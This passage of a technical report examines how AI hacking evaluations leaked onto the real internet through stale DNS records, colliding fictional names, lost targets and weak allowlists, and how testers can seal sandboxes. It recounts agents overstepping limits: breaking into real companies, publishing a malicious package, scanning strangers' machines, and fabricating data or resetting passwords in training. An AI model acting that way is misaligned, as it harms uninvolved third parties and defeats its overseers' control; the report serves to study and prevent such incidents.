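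None of the studies estimates how likely a forgotten test name is to come under someone else's control. Their samples are mainly popular websites or names that people were still looking up, while an evaluation target may be an obscure name that only a few engineers have ever used. A hijacker looking for search traffic would have little reason to want such a name unless it sits under a well-known domain.

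### What a valid certificate proves

A website that uses HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, presents a certificate. In this file, a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name. Testers might reasonably take a valid certificate as a sign that they have reached the right machine.

Most certificates are domain-validated, which means the certificate authority checks only that the applicant controls the name. It may ask the applicant to publish a code on the website or in the domain's DNS records, or to respond to an email. If the authority accepts a code on the website, anyone who controls the machine the name points to can get a certificate. The certificate shows that somebody controlled the name on the day of the check, but not who it was or whether the same person controlled it last month.

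Liu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with can.travelocity.com, a forgotten name of the travel agency Travelocity that was an alias for an expired domain. The researchers registered the domain, obtained a valid certificate for the Travelocity name, and sent all visitors on to the company's real home page. In a similar test on a name of their own, Borgolte and colleagues released the address behind it, got the address back, and obtained a certificate. Frieß and colleagues found valid certificates on 18.2% of the names that criminals had hijacked, and note that many hosting companies issue certificates as part of the service.

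Domain owners can publish a record that limits which authorities may issue certificates for their names, but a hijacker can usually apply to one of the permitted authorities. Only 2% of the parent domains in that study had such a record. Monitoring public logs of new certificates is more helpful, because the owner normally learns of an unexpected certificate within hours. It does not detect a hijacker who never gets a certificate.

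Borgolte and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for issuing certificates. If a name already has a certificate, the applicant should have to prove they hold the existing key or pass a tougher, slower check. A new holder of the address wouldn't have that key. An honest owner who had lost the key or just bought the domain would have to pass the tougher check.

Certificates can also outlast a change in a domain's ownership. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) studied certificates that remained valid after the owner had lost the domain. These made up about 2.7% of certificates for newly created domains, and the issuing authorities had revoked only 4.3% of them. More than 192,000 were still in use on servers months after the domain had lapsed, including about 7,300 whose domains had since been registered again. Many of the domains had existed so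 briefly that the researchers suspect abuse, so the 2.7% may not apply to ordinary business names.

Checking a certificate against the target's name could give a misleading result when a harness connects to a saved IP address. The old server might still present a valid certificate for that name although the name now belongs to someone else. But certificates expire, and their lifetimes have fallen from years to months or even days.

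Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found more outdated links in systems that check ownership only once than in systems that keep checking it. At Maven Central, a library of Java software, 15% of the publishing names based on domains remained after the ownership that justified them had ended. In an Ethereum naming service, 24% of the links stored permanently were outdated, but none of the links checked at every use were. A target list that is verified only when it is written resembles the systems that check once.

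A certificate check is still worth having. Suppose the testing firm in the invented example had listed its target as practice.example.com, and the record for that name still pointed to 203.0.113.25. In September the name would resolve normally and lead to the booking company's portal. If the harness required a valid certificate for practice.example.com, the run would stop, because the booking company would have a certificate for its own domain and no reason to get one for the testing firm's.

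The certificate check would only work if the testers had given the original target a proper certificate and left the check on. Practice targets are insecure on purpose, and many probably use unencrypted traffic or a certificate the testers made themselves.

It would also fail if the name had been an alias to an abandoned hosting account, because whoever took over the account could have a valid certificate for practice.example.com. The agent would then be attacking a stranger's site on a hosting company's servers, under a domain the testers still own.

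## Invented names that turn out to be real

When a subdomain is hijacked, the testers still own the domain in their target list, but scenario writers also use names they have never owned. A realistic hacking exercise needs a company to attack, with a name, a website and perhaps its own software. A name in one of Irregular's exercises collided with a real domain in 2026, when several of the largest AI developers were using its exercises.

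### The company in the exercise

The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company access sensitive data in a production database. The model had to explore the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular built a simulated network and chose a company name it believed was unused, but its background check missed a little-known real domain with the same name.

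The shared name would have been harmless on a sealed network, but the test machines had internet access by mistake, so the agent could reach both the simulated company and the real website.

Anthropic found four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 moved from the simulated target to the real company. In a September assessment, Anthropic reconstructs the most aggressive run. The task was to find the name of a user of the fictional company's chat application. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the simulated target without finding the user's name. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. In about 150 more actions, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, read private data and deleted an account. It lost access when the site's backend stopped responding.

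The agent was almost 88% of the way through that run when it found the real company, so a reviewer who read only the first thousand actions would have seen a normal test. Irregular likewise says that the incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a simulation, and that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

Irregular doesn't say how many of the simulations behind that rate used the scenario with the colliding name. Anthropic's four runs came from a review of 141,006, which also covered many unrelated exercises. The rate among runs of the flawed scenario could therefore be much higher. Even a low overall rate can produce incidents, because Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a typical model release. At exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of at least one incident.

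### Four developers and one testing company

Anthropic made the first public disclosure, and three other developers followed. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had mistaken a real website for part of an Irregular exercise. Meta made its announcement a day later, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed its own case in September after a newspaper report, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026).

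| Developer | Made public in 2026 | What the accounts say about the name | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | The fictional company shared its name with an active website | Reached a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| OpenAI | 4 August | The fictional target's name coincided with a real domain | Exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for the same site |
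| Meta | 5 August | Meta's quoted statement doesn't mention a name | Exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service |
| Google | 18 September | Kerns reports that a real company used the fictional name | Entered three companies' systems and stopped |

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had acted much as other companies' models had in earlier incidents. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same" issue Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular also wrote in a post that different models targeted the colliding domain, so models from more than one developer probably broke into the same business. Anthropic's transcripts support this. Opus 4.7 found that others had been there before it and had left user accounts such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents created.

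Irregular also says that the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue, which began with a single scenario. That description fits the name collision better than it fits everything Anthropic disclosed. The three incidents in Anthropic's July report each used a different fictional scenario, and only one involved a company name that matched a real one. All three involved the same testing company and an open internet connection.

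Google's case is the hardest to classify. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Gemini guessed a password in one run and used login details from public code repositories in two others. One fictional name is unlikely to have matched three companies. Irregular mentions a run in which a model drifted to a site with a somewhat similar name and found publicly posted credentials, and this may be one of Google's three. The public accounts don't explain how Gemini reached each company.

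Irregular plays down the incident as evidence about the models. The real site lacked several common security measures, and Irregular argues that most leading models could easily have exploited it. That seems right about their hacking skill. It also means that an invented name is most dangerous when it matches a small, poorly defended business, the kind a quick background check is most likely to miss.

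### Directions to the target, but no boundary

Irregular emphasises that the instructions gave internal addresses for the target, and says that the models went to the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions". Anthropic emphasises that the instructions did not state a scope, and adds that nothing limited where Claude could search for the flag.

The two accounts are compatible. An agent given an internal address knows where to start, and in the run Anthropic reconstructed, the agent started there and stayed for about 1,800 actions. But the agent can't infer from the address that a website with the company's name is off limits. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained the scope.

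The companies also explain the open connection differently. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with its testing partner and says neither side knew about it. OpenAI says the exercises were supposed to be isolated and blames a misconfiguration. Irregular agrees the access was unintentional, but adds that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test because real attackers use the internet. It now plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions and agree on them with its customers.

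The risk from an invented name depends on whether the exercise has internet access. A writer who believes the exercise will run in a sealed environment has little reason to worry about who owns a domain. If someone later runs the same scenario unchanged but with internet access, the name points to a real machine.

### A package that nobody had published

An invented name can also cause harm when it matches nothing. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a document inside the exercise gave setup instructions for a fictional company's new developers. One step was to install a Python package from PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get their software, but no package with that name existed there.

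Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under the name, and it ran on 15 outside systems. PyPI removed it in less than an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them. But one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database.

This name would have passed a check for existing owners because it had none. But anyone can publish a package under an unclaimed name on a public registry, and in this case the agent did so itself. An unregistered domain name carries a similar risk, though an agent would normally need to pay to register it.

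Anthropic is unsure whether the scenario's writers intended the missing package as a way to solve the challenge. If they did, the exercise needed a package registry inside the sandbox, where the agent could have published the same file without affecting anyone.

### When the name becomes real later

Even a thorough check shows only that a name is free that day. Irregular points out that people create new domains all the time, so a scenario that overlapped with no real website when its engineers wrote it may overlap with one a year later.

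For years, many software developers gave the websites on their own computers made-up names ending in .dev. This was safe as long as .dev didn't exist on the public internet. Google then acquired .dev, and in December 2017 its Chrome browser began to require encrypted connections for every .dev name, so many developers' private sites stopped loading. Google opened .dev to public registration in 2019, so an old made-up name can now lead to a stranger's website if the developer's own DNS settings don't intercept it.

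Engineers used the address 1.1.1.1 as a dummy value because no registry had handed out the block that contains it, and some manufacturers built it into equipment such as Wi-Fi login systems. In 2010 the block went to APNIC, the registry that distributes addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. When engineers tested the address that year, stray traffic swamped the connection they had set up to receive it. The internet company Cloudflare has run a public DNS service there since 2018. Some people couldn't reach the service at first because equipment on their own networks was already using the address.

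In both cases the name or address was merely unused, and people treated it as though it would stay that way.

### Names and addresses that nobody can register

Several documents in the RFC series, where internet engineers publish standards and technical guidance, set aside names and addresses that are safe to use as placeholders. RFC 2606, from 1999, reserves several domain names, and RFC 6761, from 2013, explains how DNS software should treat them. RFC 5737, from 2010, reserves IP addresses for use in documentation. The private address ranges described earlier come from RFC 1918, published in 1996.

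| Reserved name or address | Suitable use in an exercise |
|---|---|
| Names ending in .test | Working machines inside the sandbox |
| Names ending in .example, and example.com, example.net and example.org | Names in scenario documents |
| Names ending in .invalid | Names that must never lead anywhere |
| 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255, 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.255, and 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255 | Addresses in documents and sample logs |
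| Private ranges, such as those beginning with 10 or 192.168 | Addresses of working machines inside the sandbox |

The .test ending suits a live exercise best. The testers run a DNS server inside the sandbox that gives each .test name a private address. RFC 6761 recommends that outside resolvers report that .test names don't exist. If the agent uses a resolver that follows this recommendation instead of the sandbox's server, the lookup fails and the agent doesn't reach somebody else's machine.

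An agent with internet access can visit example.com, which has a real web page, but nobody can register the name. The documentation addresses are meant for written examples, and RFC 5737 advises network operators to block them. Testers should give a working target a private address so that a stray connection stays on their own network.

Whoever left the "ctf@example.com" accounts on the real company's website had followed this convention by using a proper placeholder for the email address.

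PyPI has no equivalent of .test for package names. A writer who needs a fictional package therefore has to rely on a private registry and a network that blocks PyPI.

A reserved domain, such as one ending in .test, also can't stop an agent from searching online for a fictional company's name and finding a real firm. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, quotes a UK AISI paper about an agent that searched GitHub for keywords related to its exercise. The agent found a real project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the task, and tried to get malicious code accepted there. UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. No choice of domain name would have prevented the attempt, because the agent was searching for words from the scenario and didn't need a domain. Writers still have to check the names of their fictional companies, products and projects,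 and common words will be harder to clear than unusual ones.

### Would a reserved name spoil the test?

One objection to using .test domains is that they make a company look fake. Anthropic notes that hacking exercises commonly include realistic details so that the results reflect what a model could do in a real setting. A model that notices an artificial name might try less hard, or take risks it would otherwise avoid.

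For most tests of hacking ability, this objection is weak. In the incidents described here, Anthropic's prompts had already told Claude that its environment was a simulation, so a .test name would have revealed little. The name also doesn't change how hard the exercise is, since a database with a weak password is just as easy to break into under either name.

There is some evidence that artificial details make an agent less careful. In another incident, an internal Anthropic research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of the runs. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, or made other identifying details look fake, the model never backed off.

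This is a reason for caution, but a weak argument for realistic names. A real company's name stopped the model only about one time in eighteen, so it does little to protect the company. The experiment also changed details of a system the agent was already attacking, and didn't test an obviously fake name for the original target. Such a name might lead an agent to assume that everything it encounters is fake, including a real website. Testers would need network isolation to guard against that, but they need it with realistic names too.

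An artificial name is a bigger problem in tests of whether a model behaves well when it believes the stakes are real, because a .test ending could reveal that they aren't. One alternative is .internal, which ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, reserved for private networks in 2024. Nobody can register a .internal name on the public internet, and a server called payroll.internal looks ordinary because real companies use such names for their own machines. Some cloud providers also use .internal names for their own services, so testers have to make sure that the sandbox's DNS server answers lookups for these names.

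If the exercise needs a public-looking website, the testers can register a realistic domain themselves. This is cheap, and a domain they hold can't belong to a stranger. But it brings back the problems of the previous section, because they have to keep the DNS records up to date and renew the domain for as long as anyone might rerun the scenario, which may be long after the original contract ends. Registering a domain also protects only that exact spelling, not the same word with a different ending. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had a nearly identical name.

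Irregular proposes checking again before each run, which would catch some of these near matches. But its original check missed a domain that already existed, so repeating the same search might not have helped. A reserved or owned domain name is more dependable because nobody has to find every small website with a similar name.

According to Semafor, Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Until then, an invented name that matches a real domain in one of its scenarios can't lead an agent to a real website unless the agent breaks out of the sandbox or the block fails.

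## Targets that disappear during a run

A test agent can reach a stranger's machine even when every name and address in its instructions is correct. If the target stops responding partway through a run, the agent still has a flag to find and may start looking for it elsewhere. This happened in two of the four incidents Anthropic has disclosed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the fullest account of both.

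### Why an agent tries the neighbours

Searching nearby addresses makes sense on a closed practice network, because the testers own every machine there and an intruder often has to go through several to reach the one that holds the flag. If one machine goes down, the next address may well be part of the exercise too.

In a public cloud, the next address usually belongs to an unrelated customer, because random assignment scatters one firm's machines among everyone else's. Suppose a testing firm has 101 machines in AWS's us-east-1 region, which has about 16 million addresses. If assignment is purely random, the chance that any of the other 100 machines is in the same block of 256 addresses as a particular target is about 1 in 600. Almost any other machine that answers in that block will therefore belong to another customer, unless the firm has brought its own address range.

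Agents in hacking tests are also unlikely to give up early. Anthropic says that these tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Persistence helps an agent find a hidden way in, but it also keeps the agent searching after the target has disappeared.

### A target with a 24-hour limit

The first of the two runs to become public involved an internal Anthropic research model, roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5. The model reached its targets through a gateway. Anthropic had told it it had no internet access, but the target machines had access, and the model could send traffic out through them.

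Anthropic's July report says only that the model couldn't reach its target and looked for alternatives online. The September assessment explains that the test environment had automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. It also numbers the model's actions, so the order of events is fairly clear.

| Action | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0–471 | The model works on its assigned target |
| 486 | It finds that the target is dead |
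| 597–628 | It tests whether the internet it can reach is real and concludes that it is a "sealed replica" |
| 740–767 | It scans the block of addresses around the target and takes the machines that answer for other competitors' targets |
| 772–1028 | It attacks several neighbouring systems and gets into one |
| 1100–1237 | It continues through neighbouring applications and sees a real company's name |
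| 1238 | It recognises the company as real, declares it out of scope and stops attacking it |

After finding its target dead, the model took about 750 more actions, more than half of the run, before calling off the attack. According to the July report, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It got into one system, where it downloaded files and left a script that allowed remote control.

The theory about other competitors had some basis, because organisers of hacking competitions often give each team its own copy of a target, and those copies can have neighbouring addresses. But this test involved a single agent and no other teams. Even in a real competition, another team's copy would not normally be a legitimate target. Anthropic reports that the model nevertheless concluded that the neighbouring machines were in scope.

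Shutting down the target removed the one machine the model was supposed to attack, but the model's route to the internet stayed open, leaving strangers' machines within reach. The assessment doesn't identify which machine was still forwarding the model's traffic, though the model's reasoning after the shutdown mentions a "jump host", a machine used to reach others behind it. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that isolation controls had not been set up for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

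Anthropic corrected its account of the damage on 10 September, a day after publishing the assessment. It had written that the model broke into several neighbouring systems, but the model had tried several and got into only one. The corrected version matches the July report, which described one compromised company. The assessment's timeline chart still refers to break-ins at "neighboring hosts", so anyone who relies on it will overstate the number of victims.

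### A target that the agent knocked offline

The other run, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise was different, but SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* confirms that Irregular had built it too. Anthropic missed this run in its first review and disclosed it in September.

Here the agent disabled the target itself, by giving it an IP address that conflicted with another machine's. Two machines on a network can't reliably share an address, because traffic meant for one may go to the other. The run then went as follows:

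1. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and used a command to end it. The command failed because Anthropic's own harness was misconfigured.
2. It tried to reach the target by other permitted means, without success.
3. It explored its surroundings and found a way out to the internet.
4. It found a third party's machine that it could access and concluded that the machine was part of the exercise.
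5. It gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information.
6. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process.

The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, for a total of eight attempts. The first attempt came before it had looked for anything outside the exercise, so a person who saw the failed command could have ended the run before anyone was harmed. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the other three, largely because the model tried to stop.

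It isn't clear from the public account exactly how the model chose the machine it broke into. The model's reasoning suggests that it was searching near its target. A few actions before action 911, it considered that the machines it was seeing might be unrelated cloud machines. At action 911, it wondered whether one address belonged to "just another random Windows server" in the same range. By action 1271, it had returned to the idea that the machines belonged to the exercise, because a group of them had started at the same time. A freshly built exercise would explain that, but so would a company starting its servers with a script.

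The route to the internet was the same one the research model later used. The incidents in the July report date from April onwards, so the opening had existed for at least two months when the research model found it. If somebody had investigated the failed abort command in January, they might have found the opening as well.

The research model may have needed only a clear way to stop. When Anthropic re-ran it from the point where it lost its target, this time with a working command to end the task, the model gave up every time.

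### When the run lasts longer than the target

Anthropic says the runs in its four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a target lasts 24 hours, a 34-hour run cannot finish before the target disappears, and a 10-hour run can finish only if the agent starts within 14 hours of the target's launch.

Anthropic hasn't published how long the research model's run lasted or when its target started. The action numbers suggest that the target disappeared well before the agent had worked for 24 hours. The model noticed the disappearance at action 486 of about 1,329, or 37% of the way through. At a steady pace, that would be about 4 hours into a 10-hour run or 12 hours into a 34-hour one.

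The target may have been running for hours before the agent began, or the figure for active work may exclude time the agent spent waiting. The early actions may also have taken much longer than the later ones. If they didn't, a limit of 24 working hours would not have prevented the problem in this run. Testers need to compare the target's shutdown time with the clock time when the run will end.

The two limits are hard to compare when they use different units. The research model's target had a limit in hours, while the Opus 4.6 run ended when its token budget ran out. How long a token budget lasts depends on how fast the model writes and how long its commands take. A slow network or a busy server could push a run past its target's shutdown time even if the settings stayed the same.

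Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has explained the choice of 24 hours, but an automatic shutdown is reasonable in itself. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results from thousands of simulations, so many of the long ones have to run in parallel, which can require a large number of deliberately vulnerable machines. Any left running by mistake would cost money and could attract real intruders. The danger came from letting the agent continue after its target had been shut down.

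If targets had longer lifetimes, fewer runs would lose them, but this wouldn't help if a target crashed or the agent broke it, as Opus 4.6 did. Inspect's standard design creates a new target for every attempt, which avoids the timing problem.

### Tasks that have no solution

Two runs are too few to establish that losing a target makes an agent leave its exercise. Other evidence also suggests that it does, but that evidence comes from tasks that were impossible, or seemed impossible, for other reasons.

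AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026, including the one in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a GitHub project. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the scope.

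AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but it doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains the behaviour. Some agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. The report doesn't compare how often this happened with and without the faulty prompt, so the size of the prompt's effect is unknown.

Anthropic found similar conduct while training Mythos 5. Some training tasks asked the model to operate simulated websites and applications. In some of these tasks, a flaw made the intended solution unavailable, and the model responded by fabricating data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other accounts' passwords. In about 0.025% of the training, it excused reckless or dishonest conduct on the grounds that the environment was simulated. The environment really was simulated, so nobody was harmed,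 but the model was still practising ways around a missing solution.

During a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems that included broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities to cheat. It doesn't give a separate figure for impossible tasks, and training environments may have different faults from hacking exercises. Still, a large set of exercises probably includes some targets that don't work.

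Anthropic also trains models on deliberately impossible tasks, where the only way to earn a reward is to accept failure. It had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5 but left them out of the final model, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now considers that a mistake.

An agent can also leave an exercise without losing its target. In the incident with the malicious Python package, Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 of 1,881, and Anthropic reports no outage. The Opus 4.7 incident is closer to the two runs described here. Anthropic's July report says that the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, while the September assessment describes a long, unsuccessful attack on it. In both accounts, the model turned to the real company only after it had failed inside the exercise. So in three of the four incidents, the agent got stuck before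 it attacked anyone outside.

### No public case of a stale pointer

There appears to be no public case of a test agent following a stale IP address or a dangling DNS record to a new owner. The two runs with lost targets are not examples of this. The research model found its victim by scanning other addresses after its own target had shut down. In the January run, the agent itself changed an address, and Anthropic reports only that the target became unreachable.

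The other disclosures, including those from Irregular and AISI, don't describe one either. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update.

Google's case remains uncertain because Gemini's exact routes aren't public. At Epoch AI, agents probed the website and impersonated staff during three events in October. More than one route could explain these events.

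The largest search so far is Anthropic's second review, which covered about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The review found no further incidents as severe as the four already known, but an agent that probed a stranger's server and failed to get in might not have counted as that severe.

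A run against a stale address would also be unusually hard to recognise from its transcript. In the transcripts of the known incidents, the agent clearly switches from its assigned target to something else. An agent with a stale address attacks the address in its instructions throughout the run, so a reviewer who compares its actions with its instructions will find that they match. To discover the mistake, the reviewer would need to know who held the address on the day of the run.

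A target that disappears could create a stale address during a run. AWS can give an ordinary public address to another customer 30 minutes after the target shuts down. The research model's target almost certainly had a public address, since its neighbours were strangers, but Anthropic doesn't name the cloud provider or report that anyone else received the address. If an agent kept trying such an address for another ten hours, the new customer's machine might eventually answer, and it would look to the agent as if the target had come back online.

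## What network allowlists check and how they go out of date

An allowlist entry specifies a network location but not its owner. If a target went offline and a stranger's machine came online at the same address, the allowlist would normally let the agent keep attacking, because the address would still be listed. Whoever writes the entry assumes that the owner will stay the same, which is riskier for some kinds of entry than others.

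### Single addresses and address ranges

The simplest allowlist entry is one IP address, often with a port (the number that identifies a service on a machine). The firewall compares the destination of each outgoing packet with the list and drops the packet if nothing matches. This works as long as the testers hold the address. In the invented example, the entry for 203.0.113.25 began to permit traffic to the booking company on 20 July, although nobody had changed the firewall since March.

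An entry can also cover a range, such as 10.0.5.0/24, which includes all the addresses that start with 10.0.5. The "24" means that the first 24 of an address's 32 bits have to match, and the remaining 8 bits allow 2^8, or 256, addresses. Such a rule is sensible on a private network, but in a public cloud whose customers hold 90% of the addresses, as in many of Pauley and colleagues' simulations, a /24 rule written for one target also permits traffic to about 230 addresses held by other customers.

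The number of addresses a rule allows matters most when an agent scans beyond its target. Anthropic's research model scanned the block of addresses around its unresponsive target. A rule allowing only the target's exact address would have stopped that scan, while a rule allowing the whole block would have permitted it.

Testers sometimes allow very wide ranges because they need a cloud service whose addresses keep changing. AWS publishes a list of its ranges, which a tester can copy into a firewall, but those ranges also contain other customers' machines. The copy also goes out of date. Somebody fixes the rule when AWS adds a range, because the service stops working for some users, but an entry for a range that AWS has given up causes no errors and may later lead to a different company.

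Address rules are also weak on shared hosting, where many customers' sites use the same address and the rule can't tell them apart.

### Domain names

Packets carry addresses rather than names, so a firewall must translate any domain name in its rules into addresses. The crudest method is to look up the name once, when the firewall loads the rule. The Linux firewall tool iptables does this, and its manual calls using DNS names in rules "a really bad idea". The firewall keeps enforcing whatever address the name had at that time, even though the tester sees a domain name in the configuration.

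A better method is to update the permitted addresses as the DNS record changes. UK AISI's Kubernetes version of Inspect does this with Cilium, an open-source networking system. When a program in the sandbox looks up a name, Cilium intercepts the lookup and checks the name against the permitted ones. If it matches, Cilium adds the addresses in the answer to those the sandbox may reach, then removes them some time after the answer expires.

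Cilium's documentation recommends identifying outside services by name rather than address, because their addresses change often and address rules are hard to maintain. That is good advice as long as the same company controls the service the name points to, but a name-based rule still applies when the DNS record is dangling. If the testers delete a hosting account and leave its DNS alias in place, whoever claims the account can move the site to new servers, and the firewall will automatically permit the new addresses.

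Cached lookups cause a shorter-lived problem. After the testers correct a record and release the old address, a sandbox that looked up the name just before the change can keep using that address, and the firewall will keep permitting it even if another customer now holds it. Operators can also configure Cilium to keep addresses past the record's time to live (TTL), which prevents broken connections but lengthens the period in which the address may belong to somebody else.

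A harness can reduce the risk by clearing its caches and looking up every name again before each run, but this doesn't help if the DNS record itself is out of date.

### Wildcard names

A wildcard entry such as *.example.com permits traffic to names under example.com, so nobody has to add each new machine when an exercise creates them often. Which names the entry matches depends on the tool. In Cilium, a single star in that position matches one level, so the entry covers shop.example.com but not example.com or old.shop.example.com. Another tool may match more names with the same entry, so a team that moves its allowlist to new software can change what the list permits without editing it.

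Using a wildcard means assuming that the owner of the parent domain controls everything under it. That becomes less likely as the domain grows and its owner loses track of old names. A wildcard exposes the test to every forgotten subdomain, while a list of exact names exposes it only to those on the list.

A wildcard in the allowlist is riskier when the domain's DNS records also contain one. A mistyped target name will then get an address from DNS and pass the allowlist, with no error from either system.

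Some hosting companies give each customer a subdomain of a shared domain. GitHub does this with github.io, so a wildcard for github.io permits sites run by anyone with a GitHub account. The Public Suffix List, which browser makers use to decide which names belong together, includes many such domains. A harness could reject any wildcard for a domain on that list. This check is simple, but it would miss domains where a company informally lets partners or departments run their own subdomains.

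### Rules enforced by a proxy

Testers can also block all direct connections and make the sandbox send its web traffic through a proxy. The proxy checks the requested domain name against the allowlist and makes the connection itself. If the testers let it decrypt the traffic, it can also check the requested page and the type of request. Testers could then let an agent download files from a code repository but not post anything there, a distinction that address rules and ordinary domain rules can't make.

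A proxy that decrypts traffic presents the sandbox with certificates made by the testers. The agent's machine doesn't receive the real site's certificate, so the proxy has to check it instead. If somebody turns that check off because a practice target has a faulty certificate, it may stay off for every other site.

A proxy also does its own DNS lookups and keeps its own cache, so an old answer can remain there too. A rule that allows a particular page on a site doesn't check whether the site's owner has changed, so requests for that page will still pass if a stranger takes over the site's name.

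The table shows how these rules apply to the invented example, assuming that practice.example.com still points to the old address and that the agent uses that name whenever a rule depends on a name.

| Entry on the allowlist | What happens on 14 September |
|---|---|
| 203.0.113.25 | The traffic reaches the booking company |
| 203.0.113.0/24 | The traffic reaches the booking company, and the agent can also try the 255 other addresses |
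| practice.example.com | The traffic reaches the booking company |
| *.example.com | The traffic reaches the booking company, and the agent can also try every other name under the domain |
| practice.example.com, through a proxy that requires a valid certificate | The proxy stops the connection, because the booking company has no certificate for that name |
| A private range only | The firewall blocks the traffic |

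The proxy works here because it checks something about the machine's identity as well as its location, and the private range works because the list contains no public destination.

Allowlists also tend to accumulate old entries, because engineers have to widen a rule that is too narrow when it breaks a test, but have no reason to look at one that is too wide while everything works. Testers can counter this by giving each entry an expiry date and a named person who has to renew it. Better still, the harness can write the allowlist from the machines it has just created and delete it when the run ends.

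### Blocking everything else

An allowlist is useful only if the network blocks everything not on it, a policy called default-deny egress. This policy handles one kind of drift well, because the sandbox can't reach a new website or a provider's new address range until somebody adds a rule.

Many common tools allow outgoing traffic by default. A new AWS security group, the firewall attached to a rented machine, allows all outgoing traffic until the customer removes the default rule. Kubernetes also allows it until an operator applies a policy that restricts it. Kubernetes accepts such a policy even when the cluster's networking software can't enforce it, so an engineer reviewing the configuration could think traffic is blocked when it isn't.

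Anthropic now asks its testing partners to allow only one outside connection, to the API that programs use to send requests to the model, and to keep the keys for that API outside the environment. Inspect can be stricter because its harness calls the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox may need no outside connection. If the allowlist has no public entries, it can't go out of date in a way that lets an agent reach someone else's server.

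The sandbox's DNS server should resolve only the names in the exercise. Many DNS servers forward unfamiliar names to a public resolver, so the testers have to turn forwarding off and block lookups to other servers. An outdated or mistyped name then produces an error, which also gives the testers a record of the mistake. An internal-only server would have stopped the fictional company's name in Irregular's exercise from leading to the real website. It wouldn't have stopped the research model, which scanned addresses and didn't need names, so the firewall rule is still needed.

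Even a network labelled "internal" may not be fully closed. In 2024, Docker's developers fixed a flaw that let lookups for outside names leave such networks.

### Testing the block from inside

In the Irregular exercises, Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but apparently nobody had checked that this was true. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and that it should have had others, including a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed. It now wants partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

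The most direct check is to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. The testers set up their own server outside it, and before each run the harness tries to connect to that server by name and by address, over both IPv4 and IPv6. If any attempt succeeds, the harness does not start the agent. Because the server belongs to the testers, a successful connection doesn't affect anyone else, and the server's logs provide a second record of it.

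A failed connection to an outside server needs a control, because the server might be down. The harness should connect to it from an ordinary machine at the same time. It should also confirm that the sandbox can reach the real target, since a sandbox with a broken network would fail to reach the outside server too.

The check has to run on every machine in the exercise. The research model's route to the internet went through the target machines, so a test from the agent's own machine might have found nothing wrong. The check should also run again during long exercises, because an engineer can change a firewall rule after the first check, at any point in a 34-hour run.

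Anthropic also recommends a more demanding test. The partner gives the model the sandbox's configuration to look for weaknesses, then asks it to try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. The test could find openings that engineers left off their checklists. Anthropic advises partners to run it at length, since an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

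The simple check would probably have been enough to prevent the known incidents at Irregular. The connection was open, and as Anthropic points out, the models did not need to break out of anything. Anthropic says in its September assessment that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. When it reviewed its own recent internal evaluations, it found several similar sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside.

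### The UK institute's open connection

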